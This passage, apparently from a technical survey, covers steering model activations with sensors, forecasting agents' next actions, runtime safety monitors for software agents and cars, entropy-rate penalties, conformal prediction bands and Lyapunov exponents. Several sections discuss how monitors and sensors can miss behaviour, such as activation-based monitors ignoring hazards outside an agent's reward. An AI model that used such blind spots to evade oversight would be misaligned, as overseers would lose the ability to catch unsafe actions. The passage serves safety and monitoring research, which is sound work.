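The limit is close to the default character's average reading, so capping probably also alters many ordinary replies. The four ability tests did not cover fiction or role-play, where a user may want the model to leave its default character.

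### When the sensor measures the wrong thing

The main objection to these methods is that they control a sensor's reading, which may not match the behaviour that matters. Suppose the sensor has weights (3, 4) but the behaviour depends on the activations with weights (3, −2.25). If the second activation was zero in every training example, the sensor and the behaviour agree perfectly on the training data. The correction (−0.6, −0.8) then lowers the reading from 10 to 5 but leaves the behaviour unchanged, because 3 × (−0.6) − 2.25 × (−0.8) = 0.

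Experiments show milder versions of this extreme case. Cheng and Amo Alonso used sensors trained on ordinary sentences to steer a small Gemma model toward Spanish. The average probability that its output was Spanish was 91% on similar text, 61% on proceedings of the European Parliament and 29% on computer code. On Llama-3-8B, the probability was still 89% on code, so the problem varies a great deal between models.

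A sensor can also work as intended and still miss a relevant difference. Lu and colleagues found that models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the default character, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across all roles, the correlation between a model's sensor reading and its rate of harmful answers was only moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52.

One reply is that designers can test the behaviour directly. Buurmeijer and colleagues changed the activations along the sensor's direction and found that the robot policy's movement commands generally changed accordingly, so the sensor was measuring something that affects the actions. The robot also chose correctly in all 50 runs, which is strong evidence of an effect but still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

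Another reply is that an imperfect sensor can still help a designer adjust the model's behaviour. In Cheng and Amo Alonso's tests, a stricter limit consistently produced less of the unwanted behaviour, so a designer could score the finished text and tighten the limit until the results were acceptable. This adds a second feedback loop around the first, and it depends on accurate scoring.

Neither reply extends the guarantee to behaviour. Cheng and Amo Alonso prove that the guarantee would cover behaviour if, among other conditions, the sensor were accurate at every state the model could reach, but they say this rarely holds in practice. Buurmeijer and colleagues recommend combining their method with a filter on the robot's actions. That seems right for anything dangerous, because the filter does not depend on the same sensor.

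### Controlling a whole answer

A model that writes one token at a time commits to each token before writing the ending. If a line of verse has to end in a rhyme, poor word choices early in the line may leave no good way to finish it. Optimal control chooses each correction by its effect on an objective totaled over the rest of the answer.

For example, suppose the state is a number that has to rise from 0 to 6 in three steps, and each correction adds a penalty of half its square. A single correction of 6 gives a penalty of 18, while three corrections of 2 give a total of 6. The best correction at each step is the remaining distance divided by the number of remaining steps. If a disturbance leaves the state at 1 after the first step, the next correction becomes 5/2 = 2.5.

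The same answer follows from a value function V, which gives the lowest cost from any state onward. Here V is the squared distance divided by twice the number of remaining steps, and the best correction is minus the slope of V. For text, no one can compute V exactly, because there are too many possible unfinished answers.

Amo Alonso and Pavone describe an approximation called Manta-LM, developed by Dong and colleagues. It converts text into a smoother numerical representation, then trains a network to produce the corrections directly. By the end of generation, its average error was about a tenth that of either a token-by-token model or a diffusion model that works on discrete tokens. This error measures numerical distance from a target, so the result is not yet evidence that the answers are more truthful or safer.

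### What further prompting can reach

In the outermost loop, the controller is a user or another program that reads the model's replies and sends new prompts. The controller cannot adjust the model's activations, so it may be unable to get some results however well it chooses its prompts.

Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a way to estimate which outcomes are reachable. The tester divides the outcomes into cells, such as ten levels of formality, runs many conversations with sampled prompts and records which cells the replies reach. If each conversation has at least a 10% chance of reaching a cell, the chance of missing that cell in J conversations is at most 0.9^J. With ten cells, 51 conversations keep the chance of missing at least one such cell below 5%.

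In one test, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model received five rounds of feedback on how formal its writing was. The formality levels it could reach from at least 90% of starting prompts covered barely half the range. Such a test can help show whether ordinary feedback is enough for a task. It is weaker evidence that a harmful result is impossible, because the calculation can miss any outcome that the sampled prompts produce less than 10% of the time, and an attacker needs only one prompt that works.

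## Measuring predictability over the next few actions

Limits on a system's state or activations don't determine what it will do next. An assessor can directly measure predictability over a few steps by forecasting the system's actions and counting how many forecasts are correct.

### Defining the forecast

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define two tasks for a policy that has finished training. In action prediction, the predictor sees the current state S(t) and action A(t) and estimates the probability of each possible sequence of the next L actions:

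P(A(t+1), …, A(t+L) | S(t), A(t))

Event prediction estimates the probability that a chosen event, such as a car running a red light, happens at least once within L steps. Access to the policy is not enough to calculate either probability, because the actions depend on future states that nobody knows yet.

The assessor has to choose the horizon L. A short horizon makes forecasting easier but leaves less time to act on the forecast. For a robot that takes 20 actions per second, a horizon of five actions lasts a quarter of a second.

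Measured predictability also depends on the scoring rule. Exact match gives credit only if all L actions are predicted correctly, while a per-step score is the average accuracy over individual actions. If errors at different steps were independent, an exact-match score of 40% over five steps would mean about 83% accuracy per step, because 0.83 to the power 5 is about 0.40. In practice, one wrong prediction often makes the following ones wrong as well. Without the independence assumption, the per-step average could be anywhere from 40% to 88%.

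Accuracy is misleading for rare events. If a car runs a red light in 1% of cases, a predictor that never forecasts this is right 99% of the time. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of events caught, is zero for this predictor.

If a probability will trigger an intervention, it should also be calibrated, meaning that events forecast at 80% happen about 80% of the time. Exact match and F1 don't measure calibration.

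Finally, the assessor decides what information the predictor may use. A pedestrian sees only a car's movements, but the manufacturer can also record its planned route.

### Four agents in Sokoban

Chung and colleagues compared four agents in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

| Agent | How it chooses actions | Internal information given to the predictor |
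|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Runs a fixed search algorithm on a learned model of the game | The simulated future that the search visited most |
| Thinker | Learns how to use a learned model of the game | All its simulated futures and a summary of the search |
| DRC | Has no model of the game, but computes for several rounds per move and behaves as if it plans | Activations from every round |
| IMPALA | Has no model and shows no sign of planning | Activations from its last convolutional layer |

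The researchers trained each agent on 25 million moves, trained predictors on up to 50,000 further moves and tested them on another 10,000. The agents always took their most probable action. The predictors looked five steps ahead, and their action forecasts had to match the agent's actions exactly. For event prediction, the researchers painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and asked whether the agent would stand on it within five steps.

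After training on 50,000 moves, a predictor that saw only the current state and action predicted all of MuZero's next five actions correctly 40% of the time. When it also saw MuZero's plan, this rose to 87%. If the steps were independent, these figures would correspond to per-step accuracies of about 83% and 97%. Thinker's plans gave a similar improvement. Some predictions still fail with the plan because MuZero searches again before every move and may find a different plan.

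Activations from DRC and IMPALA improved action prediction moderately but did not improve event prediction. Chung and colleagues suggest that these agents ignored the blue square because it did not affect their reward. The planning agents' models, by contrast, had learned to reproduce the whole board. Monitoring an agent through its activations may therefore miss a hazard that its reward left out.

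The other source of forecasts was simulation. Chung and colleagues trained a separate world model, a network that predicts the next state of the game, and ran DRC and IMPALA inside it for five steps. Predictors given these simulations did better on both tasks than predictors given the planning agents' plans, because the world model was almost perfect.

They then made accurate world models harder to learn in three ways:

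- They shrank the world model, which then made errors such as letting a box pass through a wall.
- They replaced a quarter of the agent's actions at random with doing nothing, so only 24% of five-step sequences would go ahead unchanged.
- They displayed the player up to one square away from its true position.

Action predictions generally lost less accuracy when they were based on plans than when they were based on simulations. A search can still find sensible actions with an inaccurate model, but a policy running inside an inaccurate simulation encounters boards unlike any in its training. Neither approach was consistently better at predicting events. These tests used one agent per algorithm, compared with three in the main experiment, and all the results come from one puzzle game.

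### Reading plans from activations

Chung and colleagues could not tell whether DRC's activations contained a plan or only a convenient description of the board. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) showed that they contain plans. The researchers trained linear probes, like the sensors used for activation steering, to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, its plans improved as it kept computing.

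They also changed the agent's plans. On 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, they added probe directions to the activations to favour the long route. The agent solved the level by the long route in 90–99% of cases, depending on which layer they changed, compared with 28–34% when they added random directions. Redirecting a box worked in 56–81% of cases.

These plans might not give accurate five-step forecasts, because they often had flaws, such as a missing step, and exact match fails if a single action is wrong. Bush and colleagues also trained their DRC agent on 250 million moves, ten times as many as in the earlier study, so its plans may have been better developed.

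### Forecasting events with a Markov chain

A simpler predictor ignores the agent's internals and counts how often it moves from one kind of state to another. This gives a Markov chain, a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each to each. Suppose a warehouse robot is always either in an aisle or at a junction:

| Current state | Next in an aisle | Next at a junction |
|---|---|---|
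| Aisle | 90% | 10% |
| Junction | 50% | 50% |

A robot in an aisle has a 0.9^5 = 59% chance of staying there for the next five steps, so the chance that it reaches a junction within five steps is 41%.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses such a chain to monitor software agents and simulated cars. Experts describe the state with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a stove is on or the household agent is in the kitchen. The monitor estimates the transition probabilities from past runs and intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold.

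In driving tests, a threshold with no false alarms gave warnings up to 15.8 seconds before a violation. In household tasks, prompting the agent again after a warning reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completion. Halting the agent under the strictest settings reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but also lowered task completion further.

The chain keeps no record of how the agent reached its current state. *SafetyDrift* (2026) compensates by making the state cumulative, so that it records which data the agent has accessed, which capabilities it has used and whether its actions are reversible. The resulting monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, with a false-positive rate of 11.8%. If these rates applied to whole runs and one run in 100 led to a violation, only about 7% of alarms would be correct.

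Other monitors use a world model to simulate an agent's proposed action before the agent takes it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examines how these predictions affect safety and usefulness, and concludes that they do not always improve safety. A forecast prevents harm only if the agent or its supervisor responds to it correctly.

### Entropy rate

Entropy rate measures the average uncertainty per step about what a system does next, given its past. The uncertainty in one state of a Markov chain is

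−Σ p log₂ p

where p runs over the probabilities of the possible next states and the result is in bits. A robot in an aisle has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about its next state, and a robot at a junction has 1 bit, the same as a coin toss. In the long run, this robot spends 5/6 of its time in aisles and 1/6 at junctions, so its entropy rate is

(5/6) × 0.47 + (1/6) × 1 = 0.56 bits per step

Over five steps this comes to 2.8 bits, about the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely paths.

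A robot that alternated between the two kinds of state would have an entropy rate of zero. It would still spend half its time in each, so someone who looked once at a random moment could guess which kind it was in no better than chance.

Behavior with a low entropy rate can still be hard to forecast in practice. Sokoban has no randomness, and the agents in the prediction experiments always took their most probable action, so their entropy rate within a level was essentially zero. The predictor without access to MuZero's plan still failed 60% of the time, because it had not learned the rule that connects states to actions.

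### Training for a lower entropy rate

Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, train agents to maximise

expected task reward − k × entropy rate

where k sets how much predictability matters. The entropy rate is the long-run average of the uncertainty in each state, so an algorithm can treat that uncertainty as a cost per step. But the cost depends on how the policy mixes its actions, and it changes whenever training changes the policy. Standard methods need a cost that depends only on the state x and action u. They therefore use a surrogate:

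s(x, u) = −Σ P(y | x, u) log P(y | x, u)

Here y runs over the possible next states. The surrogate measures uncertainty about the result of an action once the agent has chosen it.

The proof that minimising the surrogate works has three steps:

1. The average surrogate is never higher than the true entropy rate, because it leaves out uncertainty about which action the agent will choose.
2. For a deterministic policy, which always chooses the same action in the same state, the two are equal.
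3. Some deterministic policy minimises the average surrogate. Its true entropy rate equals that minimum, and by step 1 no other policy can have a lower one.

The surrogate does not penalise the policy's own random choices. If a robot tosses a coin to choose its direction at every junction but always moves exactly as commanded, its surrogate is zero even though its true entropy rate is not. Running the trained policy deterministically removes this source of uncertainty.

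Jarne Ornia and colleagues estimate the surrogate with a network that predicts the next state. The entropy figure is the average logarithm of its squared error, so it can be negative. The table gives results for deterministic policies on three simulated walking and running tasks, averaged over ten trained agents per setting:

| Task | Measure | k = 0 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
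| Walker | Reward | 3,145 | 2,279 | 1,794 | 1,212 |
| | Entropy rate | 0.74 | −0.20 | −1.51 | −1.98 |
| Ant | Reward | 3,014 | 2,634 | 1,612 | 1,218 |
| | Entropy rate | 0.52 | −0.41 | −4.77 | −6.44 |
| HalfCheetah | Reward | 5,192 | 5,342 | 5,687 | 4,463 |
| | Entropy rate | 0.82 | 0.11 | −0.37 | −0.97 |

At k = 0.5, Walker and Ant lost about 60% of their reward and HalfCheetah lost 14%. Smaller penalties did not always reduce reward. At k = 0.05, Walker and Ant scored slightly higher than with no penalty, though the difference was much smaller than the variation between runs.

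### Predictable, repetitive or rigid

An agent can lower its entropy rate by doing less. If a robot halves all its movements and the prediction errors halve too, the entropy figure falls by ln 4, or about 1.4, even though the robot's behaviour is no simpler. This may explain part of the Ant result. At k = 0.5, the agent's average reward fell from 3.7 to about 1.2 points per step. The standard Ant task gives one point per step for staying upright, so the agent may have been barely moving forward.

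In a simulated highway task, the penalised agents slowed down and stopped overtaking. With k at 1, average speed fell from 5.62 to 5.05, but total reward rose from 18.9 to 20.9 because the agents drove longer before an episode ended. On a roundabout, the agents instead kept a constant high speed to get through as fast as possible, because the roundabout was the main source of unpredictability.

The method worked as intended in two small grid tasks. In one, a wet part of the floor made the robot spin at random, and the penalised agent went around it, taking the same path every time. In the other, the agent learned to give up a little reward to switch off moving obstacles. That is sensible when the obstacles are machines, but the same incentive could lead a robot to block or avoid people because their movements are hard to predict.

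However, the entropy rate covers everything in the agent's state, including other people. A car that brakes whenever a child steps into the road behaves predictably, but when it will brake is uncertain because the child's movements are uncertain. A better measure for such a car would be how uncertain an observer is about its action after learning what the child has done.

These experiments show that the penalty can produce repetitive behaviour, and at high settings timid behaviour. They do not establish that the agents became rigid, meaning that they failed to respond when conditions changed, because that would require testing them under new conditions. Jarne Ornia and colleagues say that minimising entropy is not desirable in every application and may prevent an agent from learning the best behaviour.

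### Bands with a stated coverage

A forecast of where something will be is more useful with a margin of error. Conformal prediction, which the robot failure detectors used to set alarm thresholds, can add one to any forecasting method:

1. Set aside n runs that the forecaster did not train on.
2. Compute the forecast error for each run and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a permitted failure rate δ and take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
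4. Draw a band of that size around each new forecast.

With 99 runs and a failure rate of 10%, the band is as wide as the 90th smallest error. A new run under the same conditions will have an error inside the band at least 90% of the time, by the same ranking argument as for those thresholds.

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) covers several steps at once by dividing the permitted failure rate among them. If the total is 5% over 20 steps, each step may fail 0.25% of the time. With 2,000 held-out runs, the band at each step equals the 1,996th smallest error at that step. A finite band requires at least 399 runs.

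Bands widen with the horizon because forecasts get worse and because each step gets a smaller share of the permitted failures. Suppose a pedestrian's position along a pavement gains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres at every step. A 95% band for one step extends 0.20 metres to either side. If the bands must cover all five steps together with 95% probability, the fifth extends 0.58 metres to either side. The accumulated error multiplies the width by 2.24, and reducing the permitted failure rate from 5% to 1% per step multiplies it by 1.31.

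Feedback can slow this widening. In the first section's worked example, suppose random pushes of a fixed typical size disturb the plant. Under the fixed plan, the typical forecast error at five steps is 2.75 times the error at one step. With a feedback gain of 0.6, it is 1.15 times the one-step error, because the loop keeps cancelling the effect of earlier pushes.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on simulated pedestrians. With a target of 95%, the bands contained the whole path in 498 of 500 test runs, so they were wider than necessary. Bands that are too wide can leave a robot with no permitted route. Forecasting and planning again at every step helps, and it reduced the average score of the robot's path, where lower is better, from 414 to 367. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) reports a variant with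 tighter bands.

The stated coverage is also an average over all runs. If 90% of runs are in quiet aisles and 10% are at busy junctions, a band that always succeeds in the aisles but only half the time at junctions still has 95% coverage.

### When the policy or setting changes

The ranking argument fails if new runs occur under different conditions from the held-out ones. Coverage can then fall by as much as the total variation distance between the old and new conditions, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. If that distance is 0.1, a 90% band may cover only 80% of new runs. *C-GRPO* (2026) uses a bound of this kind for language models. A model calibrated on school mathematics kept its coverage well above the bound on much harder science questions, though the bound guarantees little when the change is large.

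A new policy can itself cause such a change, because people react to what a robot or car does. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated a car passing a pedestrian who moves away as it approaches. The forecasts ignored this reaction. When the car keeps its distance, the forecast errors are small, so a narrow band seems justified. Under the next policy, the car therefore drives closer, the pedestrian moves further aside, and the errors exceed the band.

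With a target of 90%, coverage fell almost to zero when the researchers kept the original band. When they recalculated it after each policy update, coverage still fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the policy had settled. Their correction adds a margin for the next policy before using it:

new band = measured error limit + κ × |new band − old band|

κ limits how much changing the band can alter the pedestrian's behaviour through the new policy. If the old band is 2 metres, the measured limit is 1 metre and κ is 0.5, the new band is 1.33 metres. The band therefore shrinks gradually, which limits how fast the policy changes. This gradual shrinking kept coverage at the target.

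In a second simulation, with six quadcopters, coverage did not collapse even without the correction. The other aircraft had trained together to avoid collisions, so a change in one policy barely affected them. The correction still safely narrowed the band from 8 metres to about 1. The guarantee depends on knowing κ, which is hard to establish for real pedestrians.

Some alternatives adjust the band continuously. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that one such method guarantees coverage only as a long-run average, so the band can miss repeatedly just after a policy update.

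*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) instead uses data from a safe reference policy to decide how far a new policy may depart from it. The method caps the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy. If the reference policy breaks a rule 1% of the time and no action becomes more than three times as likely, the new policy breaks it at most 3% of the time. The data usually allow a looser cap than this worst-case calculation does, because many of the actions that become more likely are harmless.

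The method starts from the safe policy, loosens the cap step by step and stops before a cautious estimate of the risk exceeds the user's limit. It works in steps because choosing the least restricted policy that appears safe would favour policies whose risk the data happen to understate. It also addresses a problem with the KL penalty for language models, whose strength the designer has to guess. The guarantee assumes that the same action in the same situation keeps having the same effect, so it would no longer hold if pedestrians grew used to the cars and began stepping out in front of them.

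## Measuring predictability over long runs

A forecast can be accurate for several steps and worthless a few steps later, even if nothing random happens. The logistic map, a one-line rule that keeps its state x between 0 and 1, is a standard illustration:

x(t+1) = 4 x(t) [1 − x(t)]

The table follows two runs that start 0.0001 apart:

| Step | First run | Second run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
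| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0220 | 0.0005 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.475 | 0.028 |
| 11 | 0.166 | 0.038 | 0.128 |
| 14 | 0.046 | 1.000 | 0.954 |

Chaotic systems follow fixed rules and stay within bounds, but runs that start close together separate exponentially. In one such system, an observer who knows the rule exactly but misreads the starting state by 0.0001 can forecast eight steps ahead well, but can't forecast fourteen steps ahead at all.

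### Estimating Lyapunov exponents

If δ(t) is the difference between two runs, the Lyapunov exponent is

λ = (1/t) ln(|δ(t)| / |δ(0)|)

for a very small initial difference and a very long run. In the first section's worked example, the fixed plan multiplied errors by 1.1 per step, which gives an exponent of ln 1.1, or about 0.095. The corrected loop halved them, so its exponent was ln 0.5, or −0.69. The logistic map has an exponent of ln 2, which means that small differences double at each step on average.

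A plant has one Lyapunov exponent for each state variable, and each exponent corresponds to one of a set of perpendicular directions. The largest exponent is the growth rate of almost any small difference between runs, and the sum of the exponents is the growth rate of a small volume of states. A system is chaotic if its largest exponent is positive but the sum is negative, because nearby runs then separate while staying inside a bounded region.

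The usual estimation procedure comes from Benettin and colleagues (1980):

1. Start the closed loop from a chosen state, and make one copy for each state variable with a small change in that variable.
2. Run the original and all the copies for a few steps.
3. Make the displacements between the original and the copies perpendicular again, record how much each has grown, and shrink each to its starting length. This is re-orthonormalisation.
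4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then divide each direction's total logarithmic growth by the number of steps.

Suppose the largest displacement grows by factors of 2.0, 1.2 and 1.8 over three intervals of ten steps. Their natural logarithms add up to 1.46, so the estimated exponential growth rate is 1.46/30, or about 0.049 per step.

Without step 3, all the displacements would turn toward the direction of fastest growth and stop growing once they were as large as the region itself. If a displacement starts at 0.0001 and levels off at 1, its natural logarithm grows by 9.2, so a run of 1,000 steps would give an exponent of 0.0092 even if the true value were 0.2.

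### The usable horizon

An initial error δ₀ grows to about δ₀e^(λT) after T steps. Setting this equal to the largest tolerable error Δ gives

T = ln(Δ/δ₀) / λ

With an initial error of 0.0001, a tolerance of 1 and an exponent of 0.05 per step, the horizon is about 184 steps, or nine seconds for a robot that takes 20 actions per second. A sensor ten times more accurate adds only ln(10)/0.05, or about 46 steps, while halving the exponent adds about 184.

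The entropy rate from the previous section explains why better sensors help so little. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues explain in *Predictability* that a chaotic system produces new information at a rate no greater than the sum of its positive exponents, and typically equal to it. A single positive exponent of 0.05 corresponds to 0.072 bits per step. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely adds 3.3 bits of information, which extends the prediction by only 46 steps.

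The formula also assumes a perfect model. If the forecaster's model adds an error of 0.0001 at every step, always in the direction of growth, the total error reaches 1 after about 125 steps.

### Chaotic policies in simulated robots

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated Lyapunov exponents for trained policies on seven simulated tasks. Three were simple: moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging the pole up before balancing it. The other four used jointed bodies. A walker had to stand in one task, walk in another and run in a third, and a "cheetah" had to run in the fourth.

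The experiments compared three algorithms: soft actor-critic and TD3, which learn without a model of the plant, and Dreamer V3, which learns one. Each algorithm was used to train three policies per task, from different random seeds. Each estimate used 20 starting states, displacements of 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, with re-orthonormalisation every ten steps.

All three algorithms produced chaotic motion in all four tasks with jointed bodies. With a controller that did nothing, the exponent was zero in every task, so the chaos came from the policies. This is a weak baseline, since an uncontrolled walker presumably collapses and lies still. On the simple tasks, soft actor-critic and TD3 had negative exponents, but Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic on the two cart-pole tasks and the point mass.

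In one demonstration, Young and Pugeault changed the walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees. The runs' rewards visibly diverged after about 50 steps, and their totals varied widely. If the angles differed by 0.1 radians at that point, the difference grew at an exponential rate of about 0.19 per step, a little faster than the average of 0.13 to 0.17 for Dreamer V3 on the same body.

Chaos can also disrupt training. Young and Pugeault cite a proof by Wang, Herbert and Gao that the total reward changes smoothly with the policy only if the largest exponent is below −ln γ, where γ is the weight given to each step's reward relative to the previous step's. When γ is 0.99, this limit is about 0.01. Above the limit, a small policy update can change the total reward abruptly.

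Learned policies are not always chaotic. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, studied policies with memory in mazes and video games. After the policies had adapted to a task, their exponents over 1,000 steps were consistently negative, while those of untrained networks were positive. The tasks may explain part of the difference from the walkers. The maze or game restarts after each episode, which returns the environment to the same conditions, whereas a walker has to correct its own deviations.

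### Penalising divergence during training

Dreamer V3 trains its policy on futures simulated by its learned model. The model's predictions are random, so repeated simulations from one state differ, and their spread roughly measures divergence. Young and Pugeault simulated three futures from each state and added the variance of the predicted states and of the model's internal state to the training loss.

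The horizons below follow from the exponents, with an initial error of 0.0001 and a tolerance of 1:

| Task | Exponent, standard | Exponent, regularised | Horizon in steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.033 | −0.028 | 283 → no limit | 870 → 881 |
| Cart-pole balance | 0.025 | 0.023 | 370 → 399 | 979 → 971 |
| Cart-pole swing-up | 0.015 | 0.024 | 618 → 392 | 781 → 866 |
| Walker standing | 0.169 | 0.065 | 55 → 141 | 973 → 962 |
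| Walker walking | 0.161 | 0.141 | 57 → 66 | 949 → 951 |
| Walker running | 0.135 | 0.111 | 68 → 83 | 646 → 698 |
| Cheetah running | 0.034 | 0.028 | 273 → 325 | 738 → 675 |

The exponent fell in six tasks but became negative in only one. In the walker's walking task, the extra nine steps would make little practical difference.

Young and Pugeault then tested the policies on six of the tasks with random noise added to every observation, although the policies had trained without noise. The regularised policies earned more reward in four tasks and about the same in the other two, walker standing and cheetah running.

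The exponent predicted these gains poorly. The standing walker's exponent fell the most, and its movements varied less, but its reward under noise did not clearly improve. Cart-pole swing-up improved despite a higher exponent. With only three seeds per task, some of these differences may be due to chance, but the penalty probably also helps in ways that the exponent does not measure.

### Turning a positive exponent negative

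Tracking a reference trajectory can stop runs from separating. Suppose small differences grow by a factor of e^λ per step, and a controller then removes a fraction c of the deviation from the reference. The deviation's new exponent is

λ + ln(1 − c)

With λ at 0.05, removing 10% of the deviation per step gives an exponent of −0.055, and removing 4.9% gives an exponent of zero. Physicists call the exponent of a system driven by a given signal its conditional Lyapunov exponent. According to *On Synchronization With Positive Conditional Lyapunov Exponents*, a driven chaotic system can synchronise with the signal only if its largest conditional Lyapunov exponent is negative.

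*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) tests the same idea on pairs of chaotic loops built from language models. If each copy moves a fraction c toward the other at every step, each step multiplies their difference by (1 − 2c)e^λ. For loops with exponents λ of 0.098, 0.437 and 0.196, the predicted thresholds for c were 0.046, 0.177 and 0.089. The measured growth rates were within 0.051 per step of the prediction. Near the threshold, however, long synchronised stretches alternated with bursts of disagreement, and some pairs settled into a repeating exchange in which the copies wrote different texts.

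A policy can supply its own reference. Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, argue that policies become chaotic partly because the reward leaves much of the state unconstrained. The reward for a walking humanoid, for example, depends only on the torso's height, angle and speed. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a policy on the ordinary reward.
2. Run it from 128 starting states and keep the run with the highest reward as the reference trajectory.
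3. Continue training with a new reward. It finds the reference point nearest to the current observation and pays more the closer the next observation is to that point's successor.

The table gives four of the twelve results, with rewards out of 1,000:

| Algorithm and task | Exponent before | Exponent after | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic, walker walking | 0.0661 | 0.0047 | 976 | 974 |
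| Soft actor-critic, humanoid walking | 0.1918 | 0.0034 | 920 | 940 |
| PPO, walker walking | 0.0455 | 0.0526 | 961 | 904 |
| PPO, humanoid standing | 0.0116 | 0.0036 | 84 | 13 |

With soft actor-critic, exponents fell by a factor of 8 to 56 across six tasks. With an exponent of 0.0034, an error of 0.0001 grows only to 0.003 in 1,000 steps. The paper also reports a roughly tenfold reduction for PPO, but in its own figures the largest reduction was about threefold, and one exponent rose. A policy can have a low exponent and still fail almost completely at its task, as the PPO humanoid policy did.

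The exponents may have stayed positive partly because this reward does not correct timing. A run slightly ahead of the reference gets the same reward as one on schedule. Even a perfectly repeating gait has a largest exponent of zero, because a shift in timing neither grows nor shrinks.

For gaits, engineers can avoid this problem with a Poincaré return map. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) defines one that records the state once per stride, for instance when a particular foot lands. The gait is stable if every eigenvalue of the linearised map from one landing to the next has a magnitude below one, because small deviations then die out over successive strides.

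For tracking to work well, the correction has to reach every direction in which differences grow, and the actuators need enough force and little enough delay. Even then, an exponent barely below zero leaves little protection against disturbances. If the controller in the example above removes 10% of the deviation per step, repeated pushes of size w can keep the state as far as 19w from the reference, compared with 2w in the corrected loop from the first section.

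A negative exponent also describes only small deviations. *Designing coupling that guarantees synchronization between identical chaotic systems* explains that, near the stability threshold, even weak noise can eventually push a system past a nearby unstable orbit and into different behaviour. Young and Pugeault likewise warn that their policies may converge poorly when the system starts in an unfamiliar state or the reference lies in a region the actuators can barely influence.

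### Predicting the path and predicting the statistics

*Climate predictions* (2013) recounts how the meteorologist Edward Lorenz separated forecasts that depend on the initial state, such as next week's weather, from those that depend on boundary conditions, such as long-term climate. The logistic map allows the second kind of forecast even when the first is impossible. From almost any starting state, it spends about 20% of its time below 0.1 and about 20% above 0.9, and its long-run average is 0.5.

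Magri, Novoa and Özalp (2026) explain in *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data* that a single long run of an ergodic system gives the statistics for all runs, because every run eventually visits the same states in the same proportions.

A chaotic gait can therefore have a steady average speed and reward even though nobody can forecast where a foot will be in 500 steps. These averages are enough to estimate battery use, joint wear or the arrival time across an open field. But if the foot has to land on a stepping stone, or a person is working within reach of the robot, the designer needs a forecast of the path or a tube that contains it.

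In simulated cart-pole tasks, Young and Pugeault found that Dreamer V3's states were chaotic but its rewards converged. In the walker and cheetah tasks, the rewards were chaotic too. The ergodic assumption also fails if a robot falls and can't get up, because averages before and after the fall differ. Statistics from upright runs alone would be misleading in that case.

A model with small one-step errors can also get the long-run statistics wrong. Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, trained networks on the Lorenz system, a chaotic three-variable model of air circulation. One network had an average error below 5% on test points, but its long runs visited the wrong states. It reproduced the positive Lyapunov exponent reasonably well but not the negative one, which describes how runs return to the usual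 region.

Training the network to match the derivatives of the dynamics as well as their values reduced the error in the long-run distribution from 19.0 to 0.7, measured as the average distance that probability would have to move to match the true distribution. This requires knowing the true derivatives, so *Watch your neighbors* (2026) uses information from neighbouring states instead. A rival method that directly matches the long-run distribution did slightly better on long-run statistics, though it was similarly accurate over short periods.

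Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, argue that learning the whole distribution of possible rewards makes training smoother than learning only the average. Suppose small differences between states grow by at most 5% per step, the reward changes by no more than the state does, and each step's reward counts 0.99 times as much as the previous step's. Over 200 steps, a small difference in the starting state could change the run's total reward by up to about 59,000 times that difference. If the distributions of next states are no further apart than the states themselves, the distribution of total reward changes by at most 100 times the difference.

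That condition is hard to meet. Rudd-Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail in a deterministic, fully observed system, and they expect noise to restore it in practice. But adding zero-mean noise to the next state doesn't change the gap between the average next states, so the two distributions stay at least that far apart. Noise would help only if it smoothed the policy or the dynamics themselves.

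### Limits of the exponent

The estimation procedure needs exact copies of a system, which only a simulator can provide. Nobody can restart a real robot within 0.0001 of a previous state, and a learned model may give the wrong exponents. Boffetta and colleagues note that when a system has random disturbances, a researcher can give both runs the same disturbances or different ones, and that this choice can greatly change the results.

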